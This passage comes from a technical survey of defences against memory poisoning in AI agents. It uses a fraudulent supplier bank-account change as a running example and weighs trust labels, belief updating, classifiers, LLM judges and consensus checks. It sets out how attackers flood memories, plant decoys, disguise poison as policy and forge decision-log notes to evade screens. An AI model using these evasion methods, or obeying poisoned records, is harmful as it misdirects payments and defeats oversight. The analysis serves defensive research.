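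This is an inference from the formula, since Karunanidhi did not run the attack with internal labels. But the margin is also zero in the table's second row, where Aegis ignored the labels, so an accuracy of about 0.300 is a reasonable guess for the same attack from a trusted channel. The three remaining terms could in principle separate the two records. The age term would probably favour 4471, the newer account.

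Multiplying trust and similarity leads to the same result. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a shared memory for groups of agents, ranks each record by s · ρ, where s is its similarity to the request and ρ is a product of six factors, including the trust in its source and the reliability of the agent that wrote it. If two records have the same positive ρ, the one more similar to the request ranks higher. The other factors help only if they differ between the two records. A bonus for verified records might help if someone had verified the old account and not the new one, but then the verification would separate the records, not the source.

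Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, report a similar weakness in their own defence, which ranks documents that a system fetches to answer a question. Their trust score is

trust = 0.45 · provenance + 0.35 · consistency + 0.20 · relevance

where consistency measures how much of a document's vocabulary the other fetched documents share. The system drops anything that scores below 0.35. Provenance is 1.0 for sources on an approved list, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for documents tagged as poisoned. The planted documents in the experiments had that last tag, which gave ordinary documents a head start of 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.18. Mohanty and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, because it supposes that the system can already recognise the attacker's documents. An attacker with an ordinary source label, they write, "defeats this term by construction".

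The same formula gives every document from an approved source a score of at least 0.45, so the system never drops it, even if it is irrelevant or fits badly with the rest. Mohanty and colleagues present this as protection for genuine documents, provided nobody has forged the label. Someone writing from inside Hartwell's mailbox does not need to forge the label, so the guaranteed score also protects the false bank details.

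A developer could also skip the arithmetic, show the model each record's label and let it judge. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents ignored this kind of label and relied on how confidently a record was worded. Even if the model did consider the labels, they would be of little help in choosing between the two accounts in Hartwell's records, because both would have the same label.

### Weighing reports as evidence

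Ranking leaves the model to choose between conflicting records. A belief-based memory makes that choice earlier by keeping a probability for each possible answer and updating it as reports arrive. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) introduces one called Nous. For the question of where to pay Hartwell, Nous would store a probability for 2085 and another for 4471. It would also log how each report changed those probabilities, along with the report's text.

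Nous gives each report a reliability, r, between 0 and 1. It treats r as the probability of seeing the report if the value it names is correct, and divides the remaining 1 − r among the other candidates. It sets r to the lower of two scores, one for the source's channel and one for how confident the text sounds. Hedged wording can lower r, but confident wording cannot raise it above the channel's score. Singh chose this rule because attackers can write as confidently as they like.

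With only two candidates, a report multiplies the odds of the account it names by r / (1 − r). Suppose that 2085 and 4471 start out equally likely, that n true reports name 2085 with reliability a, and that m false reports name 4471 with reliability b. Then:

odds of 2085 against 4471 = (a / (1 − a))ⁿ × ((1 − b) / b)ᵐ

Four true reports at 0.9 multiply the odds by 9 each time, which makes them 6,561 to 1. What happens next depends on b:

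- At 0.5, each false report multiplies the odds by 1. No number of them will ever change the answer.
- At 0.6, each one divides the odds by 1.5. After 21 the odds are still about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the true account, and the 22nd tips them the other way.
- At 0.9, each one divides the odds by 9. The fourth brings them level and the fifth makes 4471 the preferred account.

The last case is same-channel poisoning, where a and b are equal. The formula then reduces to (a / (1 − a))ⁿ⁻ᵐ, so for any reliability above 0.5, the account number with more reports is more probable. Hartwell may have stated its old account number only once. One false message would then produce a tie, and a reminder the following week would make the attacker's number more probable.

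Suppliers do change banks, so requiring much stronger evidence before the belief can change could also block real updates. If Hartwell really moved its account and sent five messages about it, Nous would receive the same pattern of reports as in the fraud. Under a rule that resisted the fraud, Nous would also keep paying the closed account.

Singh tested Nous's update, with no attacker involved, on a small synthetic set of contradictory reports about one fact. When every report had the same reliability, the update picked the current value 67.1% of the time, slightly worse than the 73.5% from believing the latest report. When each report's reliability matched how trustworthy its source really was, the update scored 100% and believing the latest report scored 74.3%. On questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, replacing the update with "believe the latest" made no clear difference.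 Singh attributes this to how rarely the conversations contain conflicting claims of unequal quality. The update needs differences in reliability, which two reports from the same mailbox don't provide.

#### The flooding simulation

Singh then simulated an attacker who floods the memory with up to 50 false reports against a belief supported by four trusted reports. The attacker's channel had a source trust of 0.2. The table gives attack success rates over 400 trials for each setting.

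| How the memory decides | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the latest report | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Believes the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighs reports by how confident they sound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nous, with source trust as a ceiling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nous resisted every flood from the low-trust channel. When Singh gave the false reports the same source trust as the true ones and changed nothing else, attack success returned to 100%. It also reached 100% when a trusted tool relayed the attacker's text, because the text then had the tool's trust level. Nous resisted relayed text only in a version where the text kept its original low trust level. Singh specifies this tracking as a requirement but has not built it. It is close to what Louck calls origin binding.

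A test with a small coding assistant gave the same results. A false claim that a project had moved its database to MongoDB never changed Nous's answer when it came from the web, and always did when it came through a trusted tool. Both tests are synthetic, and Singh assigned the trust levels by hand. The 0% figure therefore shows that the arithmetic works when the labels are right and the attacker can only get a low one, but it doesn't estimate how a deployed system would perform.

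Singh puts the limit of the protection at a channel trust of 0.5, with failure above about 0.55. The gap probably exists because an attacker needs more false reports as channel trust gets closer to 0.5. If the four true reports have a reliability of 0.9, 50 false ones are just enough to overturn them at a channel trust of 0.544, and a larger number would succeed at 0.51. Developers who rely on this bound should therefore use 0.5.

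Even the neutral value of 0.5 holds only when there are two candidates. If Nous divides the remaining 1 − r equally among the other candidates, as its basic update rule does, a report among k candidates is neutral at r = 1/k. An attacker could lower this value by first planting decoy account numbers. With six candidates, a report at 0.2 leaves 0.16 for each of the others, so every mention of 4471 would multiply its odds against 2085 by 1.25, and enough mentions would eventually put it ahead. Singh reports no test with decoys, but one seems worth running given the published formula.

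### Lowering trust in the whole channel

If the mailbox might be compromised, the company could relabel everything from Hartwell as untrusted, but 2085 and 4471 would still share a score, now 0.0 instead of 0.7. Relabeling can only make the assistant less likely to use either of them. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much the company loses when the assistant stops learning from Hartwell.

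Karunanidhi measured the most extreme loss in a version of the LongMemEval test that had no poison but labelled the records containing the answers as untrusted. Accuracy was 0.8583 when the labels were ignored, about the same as in the ordinary clean test, and 0.0417 with the higher trust weight. The share of questions for which the search found the genuine evidence fell from 99% to zero.

The effect was so complete because, at that setting, an untrusted record loses 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points, while a perfect match with the request adds only 0.45. An internal record with a similarity of 0.46 therefore outscores an untrusted record that matches perfectly. There are 15 places to fill, and 250 exchanges from one user's chat history easily include 15 that are loosely related to the question, so a seemingly mild preference for trusted sources excludes the others in practice.

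In the poisoning experiment, the same weight had let through more than one false record per question. Those records borrowed the question's wording, which made some of them similar enough to survive the penalty. Genuine records weren't similar enough, because nobody had written them with the question in mind. So a heavy penalty on a channel can suppress its genuine records more than its false ones, at least when the attacker can predict what the agent will be asked, such as a clerk's question about where to pay an invoice.

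The reader failed mostly by abstaining, which it did in 96% of its answers. For an accounts assistant, refusing to pay is usually better than paying a thief. Few companies would have all their evidence in untrusted channels, and Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a company with a tenth of its evidence in such channels would lose about a tenth of its answers. But the evidence about Hartwell's bank account comes from Hartwell, so the assistant would lose nearly all its answers to questions about that account.

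The penalty can look much more effective in a test where no answer depends on an untrusted record. In the memory where 18.7% of records were harmless but untrusted, the same weight raised accuracy under attack from 0.317 to 0.700. None of those harmless records contained an answer, so dropping untrusted records removed distractions as well as poison. Karunanidhi calls 0.700 an upper bound for that reason. Together, the two results show that the penalty's effect depends heavily on whether the untrusted channel holds the answers.

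Nous has a similar drawback. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy on the contradiction tests fell from 100% to 54%. It fell to 21% in the tests with the most conflicting noise and was 88% in those with few conflicts. The formula suggests that this happens because Nous treats such a channel as wrong more often than right, so a report counts against the value it names. With two candidates, a report at 0.3 multiplies the odds of that value by 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. If Hartwell had really changed banks and said so repeatedly through such a channel, each message would make the assistant less inclined to believe it.

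For a choice between two accounts, then, no trust level for the channel gives the company what it wants. Above 0.5, the attacker wins by sending enough messages. At 0.5, the assistant ignores the mailbox. Below 0.5, it leans towards the opposite of what Hartwell tells it, even when Hartwell is right.

Karunanidhi proposes, but has not built, a quota to replace the penalty. It would limit how many of the retrieved records can come from untrusted channels. A quota cannot completely exclude genuine evidence, and an attacker cannot get past it by imitating the question. But it would not solve the Hartwell problem, because the true and false account numbers would fall under the same quota, and the system would again choose between them by similarity.

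### Labels for individual authors

Unlike a lower-trust label, a narrower label can help separate false records from true ones, provided that it applies to them at different rates. Suppose that five people send messages from Hartwell's accounts address, each with a separate sign-in, and that an outside bookkeeper wrote 50 of the 1,000 records, including all 12 false ones. The label "written by the bookkeeper" then applies to every false record but to only 38 of the 988 true ones, a likelihood ratio of 26. The chance that a record is false is 24% if the bookkeeper wrote it and zero if anyone else did. A reviewer with time for 50 records would find all 12 false ones by checking the bookkeeper's.

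*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents that stores, with each record, the identity of the agent that wrote it, the protocol it arrived by, the agent's trust level at the time, and a log of later changes. An administrator who finds that one agent has gone wrong can isolate everything it wrote and leave the other records alone. If all the records from a channel shared a single label, the administrator would have to keep or discard them all.

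But the system can't determine how much to trust an author from a name alone. Before anyone discovers the problem, it needs some other reason to score the bookkeeper lower than the finance manager. A company might know that one of them is a contractor or has made mistakes before. SuperLocalMemory adjusts each agent's trust according to its behaviour. In a test where an agent wrote normally and then began to contradict existing records, its trust fell by 72%. The system detected the change from the contradictions and used the author label only to identify which agent's trust to lower. Each record stores the trust its author had when it was written, so the first false records would get a good score and keep it unless the system later revised them.

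The labels also have to differ between the competing records. If the finance manager's messages established 2085 and the bookkeeper's message introduced 4471, author labels distinguish the two records and the company can decide whom to believe. If both numbers came from the finance manager's account, the labels match again and the likelihood ratio between the two numbers is back to 1, even though the labels still distinguish the manager from four other people who never wrote about banking.

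*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) considers attackers who control a few user accounts, an upstream feed or a compromised internal writer. Author labels help least when the attacker controls an upstream feed, such as a price list that Hartwell's system sends automatically, because every record in it has the same author. An attacker with several accounts can spread false records among them, so that most of each account's records are true and no account stands out. Author labels can even help such an attacker if the system treats different names as different sources and counts their agreement as support.

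The company would also need Hartwell's help to label messages by author, because an attacker can forge the signature at the bottom of an email. Hartwell could give each employee a separate address or signing key. That would help guard against a careless bookkeeper but would do little to stop an attacker who has the finance manager's password.

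## What screening the text can detect

If source labels can't separate the account ending 4471 from the one ending 2085, the company could use content screening, which judges a record by its text alone. Screening usually happens when the agent writes a record to memory, and sometimes again when the agent retrieves it.

### Kinds of screen

The screens that need the least computation are rules, which match fixed patterns such as a command to ignore earlier instructions or a string that looks like a password. A classifier is a smaller model trained on labelled examples to score a text as an attack or as harmless. Many classifiers build on DeBERTa, an older and fairly small language model. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given the record and a question, such as how malicious the record seems from 0 to 100. A composite trust score combines several such checks into one number,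 which the system compares with a threshold.

Speed limits how widely a developer can use each kind of screening. Karunanidhi measured tens of microseconds per record for rules and about 200 milliseconds for DeBERTa-based classifiers, while a call to Louck's judge took about two seconds.

Aegis screens each record in stages. It checks the record's size and format, looks for secrets such as passwords and card numbers, and applies rules against injected instructions. It may then consult a language model, but only if the record has an untrusted or unknown label, is going into shared memory, or has been flagged by the rules without being blocked. A record from Hartwell's approved mailbox, labelled internal and kept in the assistant's private memory, would normally skip the language model, so an attacker with access to that mailbox gets a lighter check as well as a more trusted label.

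### The limit within one channel

A screen's true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of false records that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of genuine records that it flags. A useful screen flags a larger share of false records than of genuine ones. When both kinds arrive through the same channel, the screen can tell them apart only by their text.

Let F(x) be the probability that a false record from the channel has the text x, let G(x) be the same probability for a genuine record, and let s(x) be the probability that the screen flags that text. Then:

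true-positive rate − false-positive rate = Σ s(x) · [F(x) − G(x)] ≤ ½ Σ |F(x) − G(x)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between false and genuine texts. A screen achieves the largest possible gap, which equals this distance, by flagging exactly the texts that are more common among false records than genuine ones.

The distance is the share of messages left over after pairing off identical texts between a large pile of false messages and an equally large pile of genuine ones. It is 0 if both piles contain the same texts in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no text in common.

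F and G have to cover all the situations that the screen can't distinguish. Someone who knows that Hartwell's account ends in 2085 can reject 4471. A screen that reads only the message can't, because from the text alone any four digits are as likely in a genuine notice as in a false one. This limit doesn't apply if the company gives the screen a register of bank details, since the screen then uses more than the text.

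Suppose that 30% of fraudulent notices about bank accounts press for quick payment, that 5% of genuine ones do, and that the notices are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.25. A screen that flags pressure catches 30% of the frauds and 5% of the genuine notices, and no screen can achieve a larger difference between the two rates. To catch 90% of the frauds, a screen would also have to flag many notices that don't press for payment, and it would stop about 86% of the genuine ones. The attacker can also reduce the distance to zero by pressing for quick payment only as often as genuine notices do.

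Karunanidhi makes the same point without mathematics. A screen could recognise a false answer only if it had the true one, and then the agent would not need the memory.

### Instructions and wrong numbers

Injected instructions are much easier to detect than false facts. A command to disregard the model's instructions and print its system prompt is unlike ordinary conversation, so a rule or classifier can look for that difference. But the false record about 15 Spotify playlists has the same form as a true record about 20.

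Karunanidhi tested ten set-ups, six of which are shown in the table, on injected instructions and on harmless text. Direct injections are commands addressed to the model, and indirect ones are hidden in the output of a tool. The last column gives results on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks.

| Screen | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | Harmless sentences flagged |
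|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 0.144 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Aegis without the language model | 0.144 | 0.620 | 1.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (classifier) | 0.228 | 0 | 6.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 (classifier) | 0.414 | 0.660 | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.757 | 0.932 | 3.5% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.832 | 3.5% |

Karunanidhi's abstract reports a recall of 0.832 alongside a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but the two figures come from different set-ups. The rules alone flag 1.5% of the harmless sentences, while the full pipeline flags 3.5%. The rules' recall of 0.620 on indirect attacks also overstates how well they detect these attacks. The rules against injected instructions found none of them. All 155 detections came from the stage that looks for secrets, because those attacks happened to contain strings shaped like credentials.

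The full pipeline is still a reasonably good detector of injected instructions, though the same language model did slightly better on its own. The two DeBERTa-based detectors block far too much on this test. Each, including LLM Guard, flagged 42.8% of the harmless notes, and an agent that helps with computer security might need many notes of this kind. On ordinary entries written to resemble agent memories, both flagged about 4%. At that rate, either would block about 40 of Hartwell's genuine records, more than three times the number of false records in the whole store.

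Karunanidhi then ran Aegis's screening on the 360 false records from the LongMemEval experiment, and it refused none of them. Because the records were labeled untrusted, they were eligible for the language-model stage and so faced a stricter check than the same text would if it came from Hartwell's mailbox. When loading the full benchmark, Aegis had refused 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges because they seemed to contain passwords, so its refusal rate was slightly higher for genuine records than for false ones.

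The 360 records contain only 120 distinct falsehoods, and nobody adjusted their text to get past the screen. Karunanidhi has not finished testing attackers who do adjust their text, and recall for injected instructions would probably be lower against them.

### Moving a judge's threshold

A judge might perform poorly only because its threshold is wrong. Louck tested this with laundered records. A language model scored each record from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked a record. The test used three models, 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

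| Score at which the system blocks | Legitimate actions allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |

The only setting that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. But lowering the threshold from 100 to 75 cut attack success by more than half without blocking any legitimate actions. Louck's conclusion that no threshold separates the two kinds of record, because both read as benign, is therefore too strong. However, the test included only 27 legitimate actions, so the judge could block as many as 10% of legitimate actions in general and still have blocked none of these by chance.

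The choice of judge mattered too. In a larger test, each of eight models judged the records it would later use. This screening reduced the pooled success rate of blatant attacks from 43.8% to 6.5%. Almost all the remaining successes came from gpt-5-chat, which flagged nothing and carried out 52% of the blatant attacks. On each of the other seven models, these attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

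The judges were less effective against disguised attacks, reducing their success rate from 27.6% to 12.2%. When the attacker's text also claimed that trusted sources had confirmed it, the judges reduced the rate from 22.2% to 12.9%. But the judge running on Claude Opus 4.1 stopped all three types of attack without reducing the agent's performance on legitimate tasks. The one running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped them all, but it lowered task performance from 96% to 81%. A better judge can therefore find more of the evidence in the text, but it still can't tell which of two equally plausible account numbers is correct.

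### Poison written as company policy

The Semantic Norm Drift attack, which plants a false compliance policy in a shared document store, shows that carefully written text can get past screening. Ahad and colleagues report in their abstract that four safety classifiers detected nothing across 510 checkpoints, but their detailed results differ.

A checkpoint is one classifier's classification of one planted document at one point in the process. Each classifier checks a document at five points: when the system stores it, when the system retrieves it for each of three searches, and when the last agent writes the report. With 70 documents and four classifiers, that makes 1,400 checkpoints. The figure of 510 (508 in the body of the paper) is the total for a single classifier, including repeat checks of some documents in later sessions.

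Two of the four classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, detected nothing, even though AprielGuard's training covered memory poisoning. Of the two more general classifiers, LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports and WildGuard flagged 30%. WildGuard also flagged 14% of the documents at upload, which is more useful for protecting a memory. Ahad and colleagues say that 54 of the 70 documents passed all four classifiers at every point. This is inconsistent with WildGuard's 30%, which would be 21 documents and leave at most 49.

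Zero detections in 70 documents is still a poor result for a classifier trained on this kind of attack. But the documents aren't a random sample of poison, because Ahad and colleagues designed them to pass filters and had people check that most of them read like real policies. The result shows that such documents can be written, but not what share of real attacks would get through. WildGuard's 14% also means little unless we know how often it flags genuine policies.

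Ahad and colleagues also rewrote five of the documents as bare commands to include the forbidden identifier. WildGuard blocked four of the five, while AprielGuard and Granite Guardian blocked one each. So the policy format greatly helped the attacker evade WildGuard, but the two specialised classifiers missed most of the bare commands too. All four classifiers caught all five examples modelled on MINJA and all five modelled on AgentPoison, an attack that uses an optimised trigger phrase. A search for the forbidden identifier's name would also miss the ten planted policies that never use it.

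### Scores that an attacker can raise

Some systems look for signs of reliability as well as malice. In Singh's Nous, the language model that extracts facts also uses each fact's phrasing to estimate how reliable it is. Words such as "maybe" lower the score, and words such as "confirmed" raise it. In ordinary tests, confident statements averaged 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23.

Singh then wrote false claims in an authoritative style, such as a confirmation that a project had moved to a new database. These claims scored 0.96 on average, while hedged wording scored 0.25. Singh wrote both the poison and the extractor, and says the result is not evidence about any deployed product. Even without such evidence, confident wording is not a reason to trust a claim, because the attacker chooses the words that determine the score.

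Relying on confident wording can be worse than ignoring it. In one set of scenarios, Singh stated the false value firmly and hedged the true one. Nous never selected the true value, while always accepting the latest statement gave the true value 42% of the time.

Nous's later rule caps the wording's score at the channel's trust, but two records from the same channel still differ only in their wording. Suppose Hartwell's mailbox has a ceiling of 0.7. An honest clerk writes that the account is probably still the one ending 2085, which scores 0.25, and the attacker "confirms" 4471, which scores 0.7. Under Nous's update with two candidates, the clerk's message divides the odds of 2085 by 3 and the attacker's multiplies the odds of 4471 by about 2.3, so both messages favour the attacker.

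#### Composite trust scores

Sunil and colleagues proposed a composite score in their January 2026 retest of MINJA, the attack that makes a health-records agent confuse two patients. A guard model rates whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether its answer is correct. Further checks look for dangerous code and phrases typical of the attack, and can rerun the code in an isolated environment. The system stores only records that score highly. It then lowers each record's trust as the record ages, leaves out those below a threshold, and ranks the rest by similarity and trust.

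The checks are meant to force an attacker to pass several independent tests at once, but most of them do not measure truth. Code that fetches the wrong patient's records can be safe, relevant to the question and free of errors. Only the answer check tested for truth, by comparing the answer with the correct one supplied with the dataset. A hospital would not have correct answers for new questions.

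Even with that help, the score did not separate good records from bad ones. Sunil and colleagues ran 101 attack queries against two models, each acting as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the system scored all 23 candidate records at 0.4 or less and rejected them, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned and contained the marker "Knowledge:", which is on the system's own list of suspicious phrases.

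Adjusting the threshold would not have helped. With Gemini, every rejected record scored 0.4 or less and every accepted one scored 1.0, so all thresholds between those values give the same result. A retrieval threshold of 0.5 removed none of the 54 poisoned records. If each attack query produced one of the 151 records, the system rejected 47 of 101 poisoned records (47%) and 22 of 50 harmless ones (44%), which is hardly better than rejecting records at random.

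The ageing rule could have reduced the trust of poisoned records later, but the experiments give no evidence that it works. It would probably harm Hartwell. If trust halves every year, a two-year-old record of account 2085 that began at 1.0 has fallen to 0.25, while last month's record of 4471 is still above 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the true record and keep the false one.

### Where screening still pays

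Screening trusted channels is also worthwhile, because some poison that arrives through them differs greatly from the genuine records. Hartwell writes about prices, deliveries and invoices, and has no reason to tell the assistant to ignore its instructions or send Hartwell a password. A message that does so stands out whatever its label, and Louck's and Karunanidhi's results both suggest that a good judge would often catch it. A developer using Aegis would have to change the default so that the language-model stage also reads internal records.

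For other kinds of record, a screen can check what a record is about instead of judging whether it is true. Suppose three of Hartwell's 1,000 records give bank details, one of them false. A screen that flags any new or changed payee would flag all three, and a person could check them against a source outside the mailbox. The attacker can reword the message but still has to name the account that should receive the payment. The screen would miss the other eleven false records, which misstate details such as due dates, but those are less harmful.

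A screen can also usefully flag rules for future behaviour, such as a message that asks the assistant to forward every invoice to an outside address from now on. Such rules are rare in a supplier's mailbox, so a reviewer would have few to read. But almost every genuine document in a store of compliance policies contains one, so the screen would flag nearly the whole store. It would help there only if new policies arrived slowly enough for someone to verify each one with its supposed author.

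## Checking a claim against other memories

The text of a message can't show which account belongs to Hartwell, but the assistant's memory already has a record that lists it as the account ending in 2085. A contradiction check compares each new record with the stored ones and looks for pairs that can't both be true.

### Finding a contradiction

The system first splits each record into parts it can compare, usually an entity, an attribute and a value. The message from March becomes "Hartwell, payment account, 4471". The system then searches for stored records with the same entity and attribute, finds the one listing account 2085, and compares the values and dates. The records conflict if their values differ, the attribute can have only one value at a time, and the dates don't place them in different periods. If they conflict, the system can accept the new value, hold it until more evidence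 arrives, or ask a person.

The search works only if the system recognises that "Hartwell", "Hartwell Packaging" and "our box supplier" are the same company. Graph-based memories do this by merging entities. Lin and colleagues describe ShadowMerge, an attack on this step that uses ordinary conversation to introduce relations that conflict with stored ones. Merging places the conflicting relations near the same entity, so the agent is more likely to retrieve them together. Good matching therefore helps a contradiction check, but if the system has no such check, a question about the true relation can also retrieve the false one.

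Once two records match, finding the conflict is fairly easy. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a detector on 200 pairs of conflicting writes, and it found 98 conflicts. An earlier filter for duplicates had rejected 206 of the 400 writes, so both writes reached the memory in only 90 pairs. The detector caught all 90, and the other eight detections came from overlaps between test scenarios. A duplicate filter might also discard a genuine change of account for Hartwell as a repeat, since a sentence that gives 4471 is almost identical to one that gives 2085.

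This detector runs after the system has stored the new record, takes about six seconds, and lets the newer value replace the older one. It would detect the change in Hartwell's account but keep the attacker's number.

Some systems score each new claim by itself instead of comparing it with a particular record. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tested a gate that gave claims a higher score if they named things already mentioned in memory. The gate rejected none of 122 poisoned writes, and it rejected only three after several repairs. All the false claims named things already in memory, but only 53% of the true answers did, so the gate scored a false claim above a true one that mentioned something new.

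In a version of the test where conflicting records could reach the agents, the gate lowered answer quality by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful attacks rose from seven to nine out of 122, a change too small to mean much. The study concludes that the useful evidence comes from comparing the new value with the existing one for the same attribute, which a single score per record does not capture.

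### When the account really has changed

A genuine message that Hartwell has changed banks would contradict the old record and have a later date, just as a fraudulent one would, so a contradiction check can't distinguish them. Dates can't settle the conflict either, because always accepting the newer value lets in the fraud and always keeping the older one blocks the genuine change.

The remaining options are to hold the record or ask someone. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes a proposal from Forcepoint, a security company, to do both by holding a conflicting record until the user confirms it. The design would also give extra weight to payment instructions and bank details, regardless of their source. The article reports no test of how many genuine changes the design would delay.

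The amount of work a check creates depends on how often an attribute changes. Suppose a company has 1,000 suppliers, and in one year 50 of them change banks and two fall victim to this fraud. A check that holds every change of account stops both frauds but also all 50 genuine changes, so its false-alarm rate on genuine updates is 100%, and 96% of its alarms are false. That is still only about one phone call a week, which is little work compared with the harm of a misdirected payment. If the company applied the same rule to prices and delivery dates, which suppliers change all the time, the clerks would soon start approving everything. The call also has to go to a number the company had before the message arrived.

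Few studies measure false alarms on genuine updates. The *MemPoison* benchmark by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), which is separate from Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name, includes a test of them. In the worst case, a control that rejected every new record blocked all the legitimate updates and left the agent with 2.2% accuracy on questions about the updated facts. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the defence also lets genuine updates through.

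### Comparing lines of reasoning

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known memory-comparison defence, compares what each memory would lead the agent to do rather than looking for contradictory values. The paper's example is a record advising the agent to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems reasonable until the agent applies it to a phishing email.

A-MemGuard first retrieves several records related to the request, four in the main experiments. For each record separately, the language model explains how the record bears on the request, then the system reduces that explanation to a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path. A scoring function S measures how far each path ρᵢ departs from the group, and the system keeps the record behind it only if

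S(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρ_K}) ≤ τ

where K is the number of retrieved records and τ is a threshold. If three records about Hartwell's invoices lead to "match the invoice to the order, then pay" and a fourth leads to "forward the invoice to an outside address, then pay", the fourth stands out and the system drops it.

The system also saves the rejected path as a "lesson" in a separate store. Before the agent acts, the system turns its plan into a path and searches the lessons for similar paths. If it finds any, the model has to revise the plan using those lessons. Wei and colleagues added this step to stop a bad decision from becoming a precedent for the next one. It could also prolong a false alarm. If the system wrongly rejected Hartwell's genuine new account, it would save the path that led to that account as a lesson against paying it.

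Wei and colleagues tested the defence against AgentPoison, which uses an optimised trigger phrase, on a health-records agent. They used two language models and two search methods, DPR and REALM. Each cell gives the result without the defence, then with it.

| Model and search method | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success in the final task | Accuracy on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
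| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

In the abstract of the version on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, *A-MemGuard* reports cutting attack success by over 95% with minimal loss of utility. The 95% figure fits the retrieval column. Attack success in the final task, which matters more to a user, fell by between 64% and 94%, and two of the four set-ups lost about ten points of accuracy or more on harmless requests.

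The gains were smaller on a question-answering task, where attack success in one set-up fell from 48% to 43%. The average success rate of an attack modelled on MINJA fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. The three other defences in the comparison did much worse.

When Wei and colleagues raised the number of records retrieved (K) from two to eight in one set-up, attack success in the final task fell from 42% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 47% to 66%. They attribute this to a stronger consensus, which makes sense if most of the extra records are genuine and relevant. Their threat model assumes that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. But the check needs most of the records retrieved for a particular request to be genuine, and malicious records can be a majority of those even if they are a small fraction of the whole memory.

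Wei and colleagues also analysed the paths and found that the relations derived from harmless and malicious memories overlapped by less than 1% on average. The two Hartwell records, however, would overlap almost completely, because both lead from the supplier to its payment account to a transfer and differ only in the last four digits. Scoring the structure of the paths would reveal no outlier, and comparing the digits would give two values with no majority. The accuracy figures come from requests without an attack and do not measure false alarms on facts that have really changed.

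### Later tests of the consensus check

Checking a claim against other memories can fail if an attacker has planted enough records that support it. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called FARMA that uses this idea. The attacker plants notes that look like entries in the agent's own decision log and record a required safety check as already done. The attacker starts with three such notes and then adds ten more, each citing the earlier ones as precedent.

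FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials against a health-records agent, with or without A-MemGuard. The result was the same whether A-MemGuard used simple rules or a language model as judge. The rule-based version lowered FARMA's success rate from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. With so few trials, either difference could be due to chance.

FARMA's attacker has more power than someone in Hartwell's mailbox, because they can write directly to the agent's memory and mark their own notes as verified. The runs without an attack also started from an empty memory, so the forged notes may have had little or no genuine history to outvote. The experiment shows that the check fails once the attacker has a majority, but it is weaker evidence about how hard it is to get a majority in a full memory.

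Karamchandani and colleagues' own defence looks for signs of forgery in the text. It stopped every attack on the health-records agent and flagged none of 326 genuine reasoning records, but in an early test it gave little protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and paraphrased to avoid them. The 326 records contain ordinary reasoning, so they do not show whether the defence would flag a legitimate change to a stored fact.

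*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) raises the same objection for an authorised writer that has been compromised, such as a hijacked plugin. The writer can make its records look ordinary, or plant so many that they become the norm.

False records don't always need to be in the majority to pass a consistency check. Li and colleagues tested A-MemGuard's check in their shared-memory benchmark, where it compared each proposed claim with the sources cited for it and the closest beliefs already in the store. It rejected no false claims with two of the four model families, and 1% and 18% with the other two. With one family it also withheld about a third of the true claims. The false claims mostly got through because the sources they cited supported them, and a false record from Hartwell's mailbox would also be supported by its source. The test left out A-MemGuard's lesson store, so it doesn't measure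 the full defence.

### Voting on isolated records

Another approach is to have the model answer from each record separately and then count the answers. This comes from work on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents to help a language model answer a question. When the model reads all the documents together, one malicious document can affect how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG, which divides the documents into separate groups, generates an answer from each group, and combines the answers. A malicious document can then corrupt only its own group's answer.

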